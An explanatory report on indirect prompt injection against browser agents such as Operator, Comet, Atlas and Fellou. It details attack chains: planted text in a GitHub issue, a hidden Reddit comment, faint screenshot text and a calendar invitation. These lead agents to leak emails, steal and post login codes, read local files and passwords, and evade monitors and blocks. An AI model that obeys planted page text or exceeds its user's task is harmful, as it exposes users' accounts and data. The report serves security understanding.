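# Browser agents hijacked by webpage text and user comments, and whether they could repost the attack

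## How browser agents read pages and act in a user's accounts

A browser agent is an AI model that reads webpages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as "book me a table for Friday" or "summarize this thread", and the agent visits the pages it needs, often using accounts the user has already signed in to. OpenAI released one such agent, Operator, in January 2025. Later that year, the search company Perplexity released Comet and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, both browsers built around an agent.

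Strangers write most of what a browser agent reads. If a stranger puts instructions on a page, the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The injected text is the payload, and an agent is hijacked when it pursues the payload's goal instead of, or alongside, the user's. Researchers have hijacked Operator, Comet and Atlas, in some cases with only a comment on a public page. Since these agents can also write comments and send messages, a hijacked agent might repost the payload for other agents to read. Whether that could happen depends on how an agent reads a page, whose authority it acts with, and who else can write on the pages it reads.

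### From a request to a click

A user with a long forum thread open might type "summarize this thread" into the browser's side panel. The agent's software sends the model this request together with the product maker's standing instructions and a copy of the page. The model returns either text, which becomes the summary, or an action, such as scrolling down or opening the hidden replies. The software carries out the action in the browser and sends the model a new copy of the page. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as this loop. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the same loop, which ends when the model stops returning actions.

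Some agents read a copy of the page's underlying structure, the record of headings, buttons and text that the browser builds from the site's code. Others work from screenshots, and some combine the two. Operator used screenshots. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that reasons over the current and earlier screenshots, then moves a virtual mouse and keyboard. Which attacks can work depends on the form of the copy. White text on a white background is readable to software that reads the code but may be invisible in a screenshot, while words inside an image can only reach an agent that looks at pictures. Ordinary visible text works against every type, as *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out, so an attacker who can post a comment doesn't need to hide the text.

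Suppose one comment in the thread contains instructions for any AI system that reads it. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so the comment reaches it in the same input as the user's request. Developers do label the parts of that input. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), tags divide the text into roles, including one for the user, and agents add a "tool" role for outside material such as webpages. The model learns in training to give text in the tool role less authority, but nothing in its design forces it to do so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt.

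In the summer of 2025, Comet did not even label page text to distinguish it from the user's instructions. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the rival browser company Brave, reported that when a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to its model without making that distinction.

Developers can also state the rule in words. OpenAI's guide advises them to treat page text, screenshots, emails and chats as untrusted, and to count only direct instructions from the user as permission. This is sound advice, but the model has to use judgment to apply it, and a stranger may have written the text to look like part of the task. Hossen put a similar rule into the prompt of an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then planted a short workflow note on a page the agent had to summarize. In 7 of 10 runs, the agent still approved an outside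 program's request for access to the user's account, which the task had never mentioned. With the same rule, the attack succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs on another version of the test pages, which labelled the parties and used more technical wording. Ten runs on one small model cannot give a general rate, but the gap between the two versions suggests that the rule's protection varied with the pages' wording and layout, which an attacker can partly control.

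### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

When a person signs in to a website, the site leaves a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. This creates a logged-in session, in which the site accepts the browser's actions as the user's. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookies, so the site can't easily distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A hijacked agent can therefore read mail or change settings without learning a password.

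Browsers have long had a defense against one website prying into another's sessions. The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops code from one site reading another site's data. Strictly, its unit is the origin. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as a triple:

o(*w*) = (scheme, host name, port number)

The scheme is the protocol, such as http or https, and the port is the numbered channel on the server. A script running on page *k* may read data belonging to page *s* only if o(*k*) = o(*s*). All three parts must match, so the http and https versions of the same page have different origins. Under this rule, a script on a forum cannot read the user's webmail in another tab.

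The same-origin policy restricts what scripts can do, but not what users do. A user who copies a line from an email and pastes it into a forum has moved data between origins, but has done so deliberately, and the browser allows it. An agent can do the same thing faster, and it is easily tricked. It can open the mailbox, read a message, go back to the forum and type what it read. No script on the forum requests data from the mail site, so the browser never applies the policy's check. The agent carries the data in its interaction history, the record of instructions, observations and responses that remains available to the model after it moves to the next page.

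The same-origin policy still restrains hostile scripts in a browser, but it does not stop a hijacked assistant, against which Chaikin and Sahib call it "effectively useless." Wang and colleagues show that an agent can defeat the policy's purpose even with no attacker present. In their example, one page displays another site's page inside a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarize the current page in a text box on it. If the agent includes the framed page in its summary, content from the inner site ends up in the outer site's form, though the user never asked to move data between the two. When there is an attacker, instructions planted on the second page can direct the agent to fetch private details from its history and write them down. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and six underlying models and found that unauthorized transfers occurred consistently.

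Computer security has an older name for this arrangement, the confused deputy. Hossen retells Hardy's original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let its callers name an output file. A caller who gave the billing file's name could have that file overwritten, because the compiler never checked whether its own authority should apply to the file the caller chose. With a browser agent, the session supplies the authority and the page can choose the target.

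Cross-site request forgery is an earlier example of the confused deputy problem on the web. A hostile page causes the browser to send a request to another site with the user's cookies attached. Sites defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form. A hijacked agent passes that check because it opens and submits the site's genuine form.

The last safeguard before a browser agent acts is usually a confirmation request, in which the agent asks the user to approve the action. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before it placed an order or sent an email, and the company's developer guide lists sending and posting among the actions that need approval every time. But when this safeguard depends on training, the model that must recognize when to ask is the same model the payload is meant to steer.

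### Where the browser runs

The damage that a hijack can do depends heavily on which sessions are within the agent's reach, and here the products differ.

Operator used a remote browser run by OpenAI, separate from the user's own and not logged in to the user's accounts at first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), when a task required a login, the agent asked the user to take over the remote browser and type the password, which it did not record. The agent could then act in that account. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, worried that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default, since users could easily forget to erase them. The remote browser could therefore become logged in to more accounts over time. In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which also had its own virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing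 ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent's cookies persisted for as long as each site's policy allowed, unless the user cleared them.

Comet and Atlas run the agent in the user's own browser, which already holds the user's logged-in sessions. In Atlas, the side panel could answer questions about a page, but the user had to select "agent mode" before the model could click or type. The user could also run the agent logged out, in which case it used none of the existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Zenity Labs, in *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser*, observed that the user's first choice between logged in and logged out became the default for later tasks. Zenity Labs also reported that in Comet the model determined when to start acting. A request to summarize the forum thread could therefore lead to a series of clicks without the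 user having chosen a mode that permits them.

An agent can also be added to a browser the user already has, such as Chrome or Edge. Shapira and colleagues describe agents installed as extensions, which work inside the active browser and can directly access its tabs and sessions and, depending on permissions, local files. OpenAI has discontinued Atlas and moved its functions to a desktop app and a Chrome extension, as its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains. An extension that shares the user's sessions has the same kind of exposure to hijacking as Comet and Atlas.

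A remote browser keeps a hijacked agent away from the files on the user's machine and from accounts the user never opened in that browser. It offers little protection to accounts that are signed in there, because an agent with access to someone's email can send the same messages from a remote server as from their laptop.

### Pages an attacker owns and pages where anyone may write

Someone who wants to hijack agents needs a page that agents will read, and one option is to own the page. The owner controls every element, can hide text from human visitors, and can rewrite the payload at will. Wang and colleagues treat a site that an attacker has fully taken over as the same case. However, the attacker still has to get the user's agent to visit the page, and a browser maker that learns of a hostile domain can block it.

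An attacker can instead post where anyone may write, such as in a comment thread, a product review, a social media post, or an issue on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults. Shared documents and support tickets can be used the same way. The attacker controls only one contribution among many, and a moderator may delete it, but users trust the site and visit it for their own reasons. Blocking the whole domain is hardly practical for a site like Reddit. The threat model of Shapira and colleagues requires only that the attacker can place content where an agent will come across it.

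User-written pages also matter more for spread because an agent that reads them can often write there too. An attacker normally decides what appears on a page they own, but an agent can reply on a forum where its user has an account. In Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration, Comet posted its user's stolen details as a reply to the comment that had hijacked it. The reply contained data and no new instructions, but it was in a public thread where another user's agent could read it. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of page by posting a short public comment that links to a page they fully control.

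Posting access is an agent's ability to publish or send text from the user's account, such as comments, messages or status updates. Users have ordinary reasons to grant it. Shapira and colleagues, for example, mention a daily LinkedIn post about new research. An agent in a logged-in session can post wherever the user can, unless the product blocks posting or the user is asked to confirm first.

Reseeding is when a hijacked agent publishes the payload, or a link to it, where other agents will read it. An agent that leaks a password in a comment has used its posting access but has not reseeded the attack, because the comment contains no instructions or link for other agents to follow.

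## OpenAI Operator and the GitHub issue that leaked private data

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025, only for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, paid for a month to see whether a webpage could make the agent act against its user. In *ChatGPT Operator*, a post that February on his blog Embrace The Red, he described how he had made Operator copy private details from several logged-in accounts and send them to a server he controlled. The malicious instructions were in a GitHub issue, which any stranger could have written.

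### From the issue to an outside page

The attack used two pages. The first was the GitHub issue, a bug report that a developer might well ask an agent to investigate. It linked to the second, a page on Rehberger's own server that looked like a simple text tool.

Rehberger played the developer. In his first runs he just pasted the issue's URL into Operator, and the attack also worked when he asked the agent to investigate the issue. Operator opened the issue and followed the link to the outside page, where in some tests it typed a trial message. It then returned to the issue and went on to Hacker News, a technology discussion site where Rehberger had a test account. There it opened the account settings and copied the email address, which other users cannot see. It went back to the outside page and put the email address in the text box, and Rehberger's server received it.

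On Booking.com, the same technique leaked the user's address and phone number. It also worked on The Guardian's website and a few others. On these sites, it could expose profile information such as email addresses, home addresses and phone numbers. Rehberger didn't need to exploit a flaw in any of the sites, because Operator was already signed in.

The payload succeeded partly because the issue made its instructions look like part of the job. It presented the private data as something the agent needed to fix the fault, and the outside page as a source of help. A year later, Rehberger (2026) wrote in *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* that the agent had been "social-engineered", the security term for tricking a person into giving something away. Someone who asks an agent to investigate a bug report wants it to follow up what the report suggests, so the agent had no obvious way to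 separate the user's task from the stranger's.

Operator's copying errors limited what it could steal. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, notes that the model usually read text off the screen and retyped it, and made mistakes with random-looking strings such as the keys that programs use as passwords. An email address or a phone number is short enough for it to retype correctly.

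### Three safeguards and a monitor

OpenAI had expected hostile websites. Its system card sorts Operator's risks by who is at fault: the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a mistake, or the website may be adversarial. OpenAI calls all three "misaligned". Rehberger liked the scheme but thought "misaligned" made attacks sound less serious than they are.

Rehberger encountered three safeguards while testing. In one, which OpenAI calls "watch mode," Operator told the user on some pages to watch what it typed and clicked. He saw this on GitHub and on Outlook, Microsoft's email service, but could not tell what triggered it. OpenAI describes it as a measure for sites where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as email. If the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, Operator pauses until they return.

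At other times, Operator sent an ordinary confirmation request in the chat, usually about whether to go ahead with a particular action. OpenAI tested these requests on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and found that the model sent one in 92% of the cases where it should have.

The most intrusive safeguard was a confirmation screen that halted the task and let the user resume it or keep it paused. It typically appeared when Operator moved from one website to another during a complicated request. Sometimes it took 20 seconds or more to appear, which suggested to Rehberger that other checks were running in the background. The best of these screens described exactly what was about to happen. Most gave only a general warning that a website might contain instructions that conflicted with the user's, without identifying the site or the instructions, which left the user little basis for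 deciding whether to resume.

OpenAI ran what it calls a prompt injection monitor, a separate check that examines the screen and pauses Operator if it finds a suspected injection. *Operating Operator* (Kokatsu, 2025), a set of slides on the agent's security, lists three automatic checks. The first checks the screenshot for malicious instructions, the second checks whether the current site is relevant to the conversation, and the third flags sensitive sites. The relevance check may explain why Rehberger saw the separate screen when Operator moved between sites.

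OpenAI reports that its monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts produced by testers, and that the one it missed was a borderline case that did not fool Operator. The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. After testers found new attacks in a single session, OpenAI raised the share caught from 79% to 99% in one day. Being able to improve the monitor so quickly is useful, but it had been missing about a fifth of the attempts until OpenAI knew about them, so the 99% is a poor guide to how well it would catch attacks that nobody at OpenAI had yet seen.

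OpenAI told the outside testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and some of them built mock websites and mailboxes for their demonstrations. The company acknowledges that the testers' findings may not show the worst that could happen. Rehberger used real websites, but with his own accounts.

### Text that leaves before anyone submits it

In his tests, Rehberger noticed that Operator often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but rarely before typing.

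The agent's standing instructions explain much of this. Rehberger had obtained a copy, and *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the relevant passage. Under these instructions, Operator was to ask the user before the final step of any task with effects outside the conversation, such as a purchase or a message, and was not to ask at intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. This rule is reasonable for shopping, since a user who had to approve every click would be better off shopping without the agent.

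The rule works only if nothing important happens until the final step, which isn't true of many webpages. A script can send off each character as the visitor types it, before they press any button. Rehberger's page did this, so it captured the email address while Operator was still on what looked like an intermediate step.

Some ordinary websites also capture what visitors type before they submit it. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) used a modified browser to examine about 15,000 sites drawn from the million most popular. They found that 38.52% had scripts from outside companies set up to intercept keystrokes, and that at least 3.18% sent the intercepted text to an outside company's server. They also found evidence that companies sent marketing to email addresses that visitors had typed into forms but never submitted. These figures leave out sites that record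 typing for their own use, as Rehberger's page did, so the practice overall is probably more common.

The gap also limits what OpenAI's 92% score shows, because the 607 test tasks came from the company's own policy on risky actions. Rehberger's results suggest that the policy did not cover typing into an unfamiliar page. If so, Operator could have scored 100% and still leaked the address.

### The status change that happened once

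Rehberger also tried to make Operator change things on the sites it visited by pressing buttons such as "Update". These attempts generally failed. In one example, the payload sent Operator to the GitHub page where users set a status, a short message attached to their profile. Operator typed the attacker's text into the box but asked in the chat whether to proceed before making the last click. The hijack had worked, and only this confirmation request kept Operator from posting the text to the user's profile.

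The first time he tried this, however, Operator set the status without asking for confirmation. Rehberger could not reproduce this, and he does not say how many times he tried or explain why Operator didn't ask. It may have been an ordinary lapse. OpenAI found that Operator failed to ask in about 8% of the cases where it should have, in a test designed to catch accidental mistakes rather than attacks.

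The incident matters because a GitHub status is public unless the user limits it to an organization, according to GitHub's *Personalize your profile*. GitHub's *Profile reference* explains that the status appears on the user's profile page, on the pages of their teams and organizations, and when someone hovers over their name or picture. In one run, a stranger's issue therefore caused an agent to publish the stranger's words under its user's name. This is an early case of a hijacked agent using its posting access, though the attack did not work reliably.

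It was not reseeding. Rehberger does not report that the status contained instructions for other agents, and a status would have been a poor place for them. An agent reading an issue does not normally see the writer's status unless it hovers over the writer's name or visits their profile. Comet's later reply on Reddit, by contrast, was in the discussion thread itself.

A safeguard tied to the final click covers most publishing, because posting a comment or sending a message usually requires one. But Rehberger points out that some modern web applications save changes automatically and have no "Update" button. In a shared document that works this way, other people can see text as soon as the agent types it, so a check that waits for a submission would never be triggered. He reports no test of this on Operator, but the email address leaked through the same gap.

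### An unexplained fix

Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published, with videos of the Booking.com and Guardian demonstrations. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, linked to the post on 17 February, so OpenAI probably had the report by the end of January, within days of Operator's launch. The demonstrations kept working fairly reliably until about a week before publication, then stopped. OpenAI did not tell him what it had changed. In 2026, Rehberger credited the company with a fix "within weeks" but still did not know what it was.

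An update to the monitor, which OpenAI could make quickly, is one possibility. The monitor had not adapted on its own during Rehberger's tests. He had set it off several times, so he waited a few days and tried again with refined versions of the payload, which often got through at first. He suggested that OpenAI publish at least part of the monitor so that other researchers could evaluate it.

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3, one of its reasoning models. In the safety document for that change, OpenAI (2025) called the monitor the "primary layer of defense" and described it as unchanged from the previous Operator. The model asked for confirmation at a rate of 94%, up from 92%. OpenAI also wrote that confirmations dealt with most of the risk of leaking private data, and that a manual review of nine scenarios had found low remaining risk. Nine scenarios is a small sample,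 and the document does not cover pages that record text as it is typed. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in general or only blocked Rehberger's version of the attack.

Other gaps existed. Kokatsu's July 2025 slides describe a different way of getting Operator to disclose a user's email address, by making the disclosure look like one of the small tasks that websites often require of visitors. He observed that an attacker had to evade all three automatic checks or find something they were not designed to detect, and his method did the latter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from the same month, describes the safeguards of Operator's successor as an expansion of Operator's.

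Rehberger describes both the attacks and the defences as probabilistic. The same issue might hijack Operator or fail depending on how the user phrased the request, and a safeguard that stopped one run might miss the next. One successful demonstration therefore shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The failed "Update" attempts are similarly inconclusive, since the status change had succeeded once. Many agents may read a payload left on a public page, so an attacker does not need it to work on most of them.

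Rehberger also noticed that the safeguards tended to act just before a dangerous action, after Operator had already read the payload and begun to follow it. He took this as a sign that OpenAI had no fix for prompt injection and was trying to catch its consequences instead. He compared such agents to potentially malicious insiders at a company. He advised users to keep Operator out of sensitive accounts, such as their main email, and to create separate accounts for particular uses.

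This approach relies on the user to stop attacks that get past the other safeguards, and it makes the agent less convenient. Rehberger thought the safeguards were necessary but would prevent truly autonomous agents. Kokatsu expected users to demand more autonomy and fewer confirmations as agents improved, which would remove the check that had stopped most of the attempts to make Operator publish.

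## Perplexity Comet and the Reddit comment that took over an account

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025, at first only to people on a waitlist and subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Sixteen days later, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, reported that a stranger's comment on Reddit could make the browser give away its user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib published a demonstration on 20 August. Comet posted a reply on Reddit without asking its user, whereas Rehberger had rarely managed to make Operator change anything on the sites it visited.

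### From a summary to a public reply

The demonstration took place on an ordinary Reddit post. One comment hid the payload behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Someone scrolling through the thread would have seen only a covered passage, but the words were still on the page, and Comet read them.

The user clicked the button that asks Comet to summarize the current page, and did nothing more. Comet then took four steps:

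1. It opened the user's account page on Perplexity's website and copied the email address.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page by a route that avoided the user's existing session, and asked to sign in with that address. Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the malicious comment on Reddit with the email address and the code.

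The attacker could then read the reply and sign in to Perplexity as the user.

Perplexity emails users a one-time code that works like a password, assuming that only they can read it. Comet could read it too, so the attacker needed neither a password nor a flaw in Gmail or Reddit. Many other sites let people sign in or reset a password by email. An agent that can open the mailbox could probably collect those codes and links as well, though Chaikin and Sahib showed the attack only on a Perplexity account.

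The user had only asked Comet to summarize a Reddit thread, which never requires a login code. In Rehberger's attack, by contrast, Operator had a bug report to investigate, and following a link in it was at least a plausible way to start. Because Comet could start acting on its own, asking it for a summary exposed the user's mailbox to a stranger.

The Reddit reply is the step that matters most to whether such an attack could spread, because Comet published a comment under its user's name on the page that had hijacked it. Rehberger had needed his own server to collect what Operator typed, but Brave's attacker needed only a Reddit account, because the instructions and the stolen data were posted in the same thread. Anyone else reading the thread could also see the code and use it first. Such codes tend to expire quickly, so the attacker would have had to watch for the reply.

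Operator's status change had happened only once, but the attack on Comet was designed to end with Comet's reply. That reply contained stolen data, not the payload, and Chaikin and Sahib did not test whether a reply could include it. They give no success rate for the attack they tested.

### A patch that did not fully hold

Perplexity knew before launch that Comet had this kind of weakness. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits, a security firm Perplexity had hired to test the browser, got Comet to send it a user's Gmail messages in April 2025. The attack worked when the user asked for a summary of a page the auditors controlled. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited the firm with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet Brave's attack in July also began with a request for a summary and reached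 into Gmail. Perplexity may well have blocked the particular attacks the auditors showed it, but it had not removed the underlying weakness.

Trail of Bits did not describe the audit publicly until February 2026, so users had little chance of learning about it at the time. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists a bug bounty program for Comet but found no published safety tests by Perplexity or outsiders.

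Brave's report led to a quick response and several rounds of testing:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave tests again, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the patch works |
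| 20 August | Brave publishes |

After publishing its post, Brave tested Comet again and found that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave added a note to the post and reported the problem again. The note was up by 25 August, when Willison mentioned it on his blog.

Perplexity's head of communications, however, said in a statement, "This vulnerability is fixed," and added that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair, PPC Land reported. The statement may predate Brave's note. Both companies could also have been right if Perplexity had stopped the demonstrated attack but not others like it.

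Brave had a commercial interest in the story because it makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, based on its assistant Leo, when it examined Comet for comparison. Willison suggested that Brave could face the same criticism, and said he expected that nobody could build such an agent safely. But Perplexity accepted the report and tried to fix the flaw, and Trail of Bits had found much the same thing while working for Perplexity. Brave's commercial interest is therefore a better reason to be careful with its claims about its own product than to doubt the demonstration.

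Perplexity disputed the severity of another report that summer. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025), written for the security company LayerX, describes an attack called CometJacking. The attacker puts the instructions in a link's address, so the page needs no malicious text. If a user opened such a link, Comet could send emails and calendar entries from their connected accounts to an outside server.

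LayerX reported this on 27 August 2025. According to Gispan, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Perplexity later told TIME that the report was poorly worded and that LayerX had not answered its requests for clarification. It also said it had found the problem independently and patched it, and that nobody had ever exploited it. If Perplexity later found the same flaw and thought it worth patching, its first verdict was wrong, even if the report was poorly worded.

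### Brave's four remedies

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes that they thought could have prevented the attack. The changes differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

One proposed defense was to separate the user's instructions from the page's contents when sending both to the model, and always to treat the contents as untrusted. Comet did not do this. "If only it were that easy!" Willison responded. He knew of no convincing way to make a language model keep the two apart, despite nearly three years of attempts. Chaikin and Sahib partly anticipated this objection, writing that once a model has read an untrusted page, the browser should treat all of the model's output as potentially unsafe.

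They therefore wanted an independent check on whether each action the model proposes fits what the user asked for. This check should have easily caught the Reddit attack, since opening Gmail has nothing to do with summarizing a thread. Actions would have been harder to judge in an open-ended task such as Rehberger's bug report. If the checker is another language model that also reads the page, the payload may mislead both models.

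Brave's third proposal was to require the user's approval for any action that affects security or privacy, whatever the agent had planned. For example, Chaikin and Sahib say the browser should ask immediately before sending an email. They also say an agent should never click past a browser's warning about an insecure connection. A confirmation request that showed the user the Reddit reply, with their email address and a login code in it, would very likely have stopped the attack at the last step. It would not have helped against a page like Rehberger's, which captured the text before the agent submitted anything.

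The remaining proposal was to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that nobody could start it by accident, and to give each task as few permissions as possible. Chaikin and Sahib asked whether a browser needs the power to open someone's email and send messages when the person only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. This seems the strongest of the four proposals against the attack they found. If the summary feature had been unable to open another site or write a comment, a hijacked model could still have produced a misleading summary, but it could not have fetched the code. The proposal offers much less protection once a user has deliberately asked the agent to act, because the agent then needs some of the permissions that an attacker wants.

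Brave's advice may have influenced its competitors. Sahib claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, but he does not specify which. Atlas's agent mode and logged-out option resemble the isolation Brave had asked for, but OpenAI could have arrived at them on its own.

### Faint text and a page the user only opened

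Brave published two more attacks on 21 October 2025, the day OpenAI launched Atlas. One was on Comet and the other on Fellou, a smaller browser with a built-in agent.

Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that an attacker could write instructions in faint blue letters on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. Comet extracted the words from the image and passed them to its model without distinguishing them from the user's question. The model followed the instructions and used the browser's tools. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet read the image with text-recognition software, but could not be sure because its code is not public.

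Using a screenshot therefore protects the user from white text on a white background, but not from faint text that differs from its background just enough for software to detect. A filter that checks page text for suspicious instructions would miss this faint text, because it reaches the model as part of an image.

Fellou, by contrast, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted visible ones. It also sent a page's contents to its model even when the user had only asked the agent to go to the site. Text on the page could then override the user's request and direct the agent to do something else. Asking the agent to open a page therefore carried much the same risk as asking it to work on one, so a user who avoided summaries of untrusted pages would still have been exposed.

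Brave had told Fellou about its flaw on 20 August and Perplexity about the screenshot flaw on 1 October. Willison noted on the day of publication that Brave's post did not make clear whether either company had fixed its problem. Brave had also found a flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, but delayed disclosing it at the company's request.

Chaikin and Sahib concluded that the weakness affected agentic browsers as a category, not just Comet. They traced all the attacks to browsers mixing trusted and untrusted text in what they send to the model, then letting the model take powerful actions. Until there was a much better defense, they wanted browsers to open sites or read email through an agent only when the user explicitly asked. This would have prevented the Reddit attack, in which the user never asked Comet to open anything. It would have done less for Fellou users who had asked the agent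 to do several things at once, including visiting a hostile page.

Perplexity largely agreed about the general problem. In a post the next day, its security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", PPC Land reported. The company later worked on a defense called BrowseSafe. As part of that work, it argued that existing tests used attacks that were too simple, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. Real webpages are long and untidy, and an attacker can easily hide instructions in them.

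### The calendar invitation and the block on local files

On 22 October, the day of Perplexity's post, Zenity Labs reported a more damaging attack to Perplexity. Zenity sells security software for AI agents, and its wider study covered five browsers. It waited until the following March to publish, when it announced two attacks on Comet that both began with a calendar invitation (Zenity, 2026).

Strangers can also reach an agent through a meeting invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one that appeared to be for a job interview, with names, a time and an agenda. The malicious instructions were much further down in the description, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it read the whole description and followed the instructions to a website run by the researchers. Further instructions there presented a search of the user's computer as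 part of accepting the invitation. Comet looked through the user's folders, opened a file of dummy passwords that the researchers had put there, and sent the contents out by loading a web address that included them.

Comet could do this without breaking into the computer because any browser can display local files if the user enters an address that begins with "file://". CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* points out that this is safe in ordinary browsers because they open such files only when the user explicitly asks. Comet's agent had the same ability and used it when a stranger's text made opening local files seem necessary for the task.

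Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack, which is slightly misleading because the user had to ask Comet to deal with the invitation. The user did not have to click on anything the attacker supplied or approve any later step. The researchers refined the payload on their own test accounts until it worked reliably with many different user requests, though they publish no success rate. An attacker could test a payload the same way and would then need to send the target only one invitation.

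In one version of the attack, Comet warned that something was wrong, but only after the data had been stolen. In another version, which ran in the background, it gave no warning. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* overview attributes this to a lack of control, since Comet could recognize the danger but had no safe way to abandon the task in time.

Perplexity classified the flaw as critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026. The fix, a block in the browser's code, stops the agent from opening any address beginning with "file://", though users can still open those addresses themselves. Within days, Zenity Labs found that a variant of the address got around the block. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked.

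Brave's August attack and Zenity's file attack both survived Perplexity's first fix, but for different reasons. The file block missed one way of writing an address, so Perplexity could add that case and Zenity could test whether the addition worked. The code that enforces the block doesn't interpret the payload, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to override it. A fix that relies on the model to recognize malicious text can't be completed in the same way, because an attacker can always find another way to phrase the request. In August, Brave could say only that the flaw appeared to be patched, which turned out to be too optimistic.

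In the second attack, the invitation led Comet into the user's account with 1Password, a password manager that can sign in automatically through a browser extension. Comet could copy a stored password and send it to the attacker, or change the account's own password and take the details needed to lock the user out. According to the second post in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series, Perplexity responded by improving its detection of injected instructions, making the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, and letting users bar the agent from sites they choose.

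Zenity Labs considered the site block the strongest of these, because it applies regardless of what the agent has read. Better detection would make this attack harder, but new attacks would follow. Confirmation requests might stop some attacks, but people who see too many of them start approving without reading. But the site block did nothing until a user added a site to the list. 1Password also added settings that would have helped, including one that turns off automatic sign-in, but left them off by default. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* pointed out that only the block on local files protected everyone from the start.

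Perplexity could impose that block on everyone because few people need a browser agent to read the files on their computer. Blocking email or Reddit for everyone would be much harder. If Brave's user had barred Comet from Gmail, the August attack would have failed at the third step, but Comet couldn't have helped with email either. A company could write a narrower rule that lets an agent read a forum but has the browser's own code ask the user before anything is posted. Neither Brave nor Zenity reports that Perplexity built one. An attack would spread through the agent's replies, and whether the agent posted them still depended largely on the model's judgment and on users who might approve a request without reading it.

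## ChatGPT Atlas in 2025, from launch-week demonstrations to OpenAI's own attack search

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac computers on 21 October 2025, two months after Brave published the Reddit attack on Comet. Anyone with a free ChatGPT account could use the browser, but agent mode was a preview for paying subscribers. Within a week, outsiders had described four attacks on Atlas or on the ChatGPT account behind it. The attacks used a shared Google Doc, a button on a webpage, the browser's address bar and ChatGPT's stored memory. Only the Google Doc attack clearly involved page text redirecting the model.

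### Fixed limits and trained caution

Some of Atlas's safeguards were fixed limits on what the agent could do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), it could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other apps or the computer's file system. The product's help page, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, adds that agent mode could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or read or write ChatGPT's memories (notes it keeps about a user between conversations). Persuading the agent to follow a payload does not get around these limits. If they worked as described, an attack like the calendar invitation that led Comet to a file of passwords would have failed in Atlas when the agent tried to open the file.

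The other safeguards depended on the model or the user. OpenAI trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and to ask before many important actions, and it ran separate systems to detect attacks. Users could hide a site's pages from ChatGPT, run the agent logged out, or decide site by site whether it could use their login, as Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) explains. OpenAI warned users in agent mode that attackers might still get through and "take actions as you on logged in sites."

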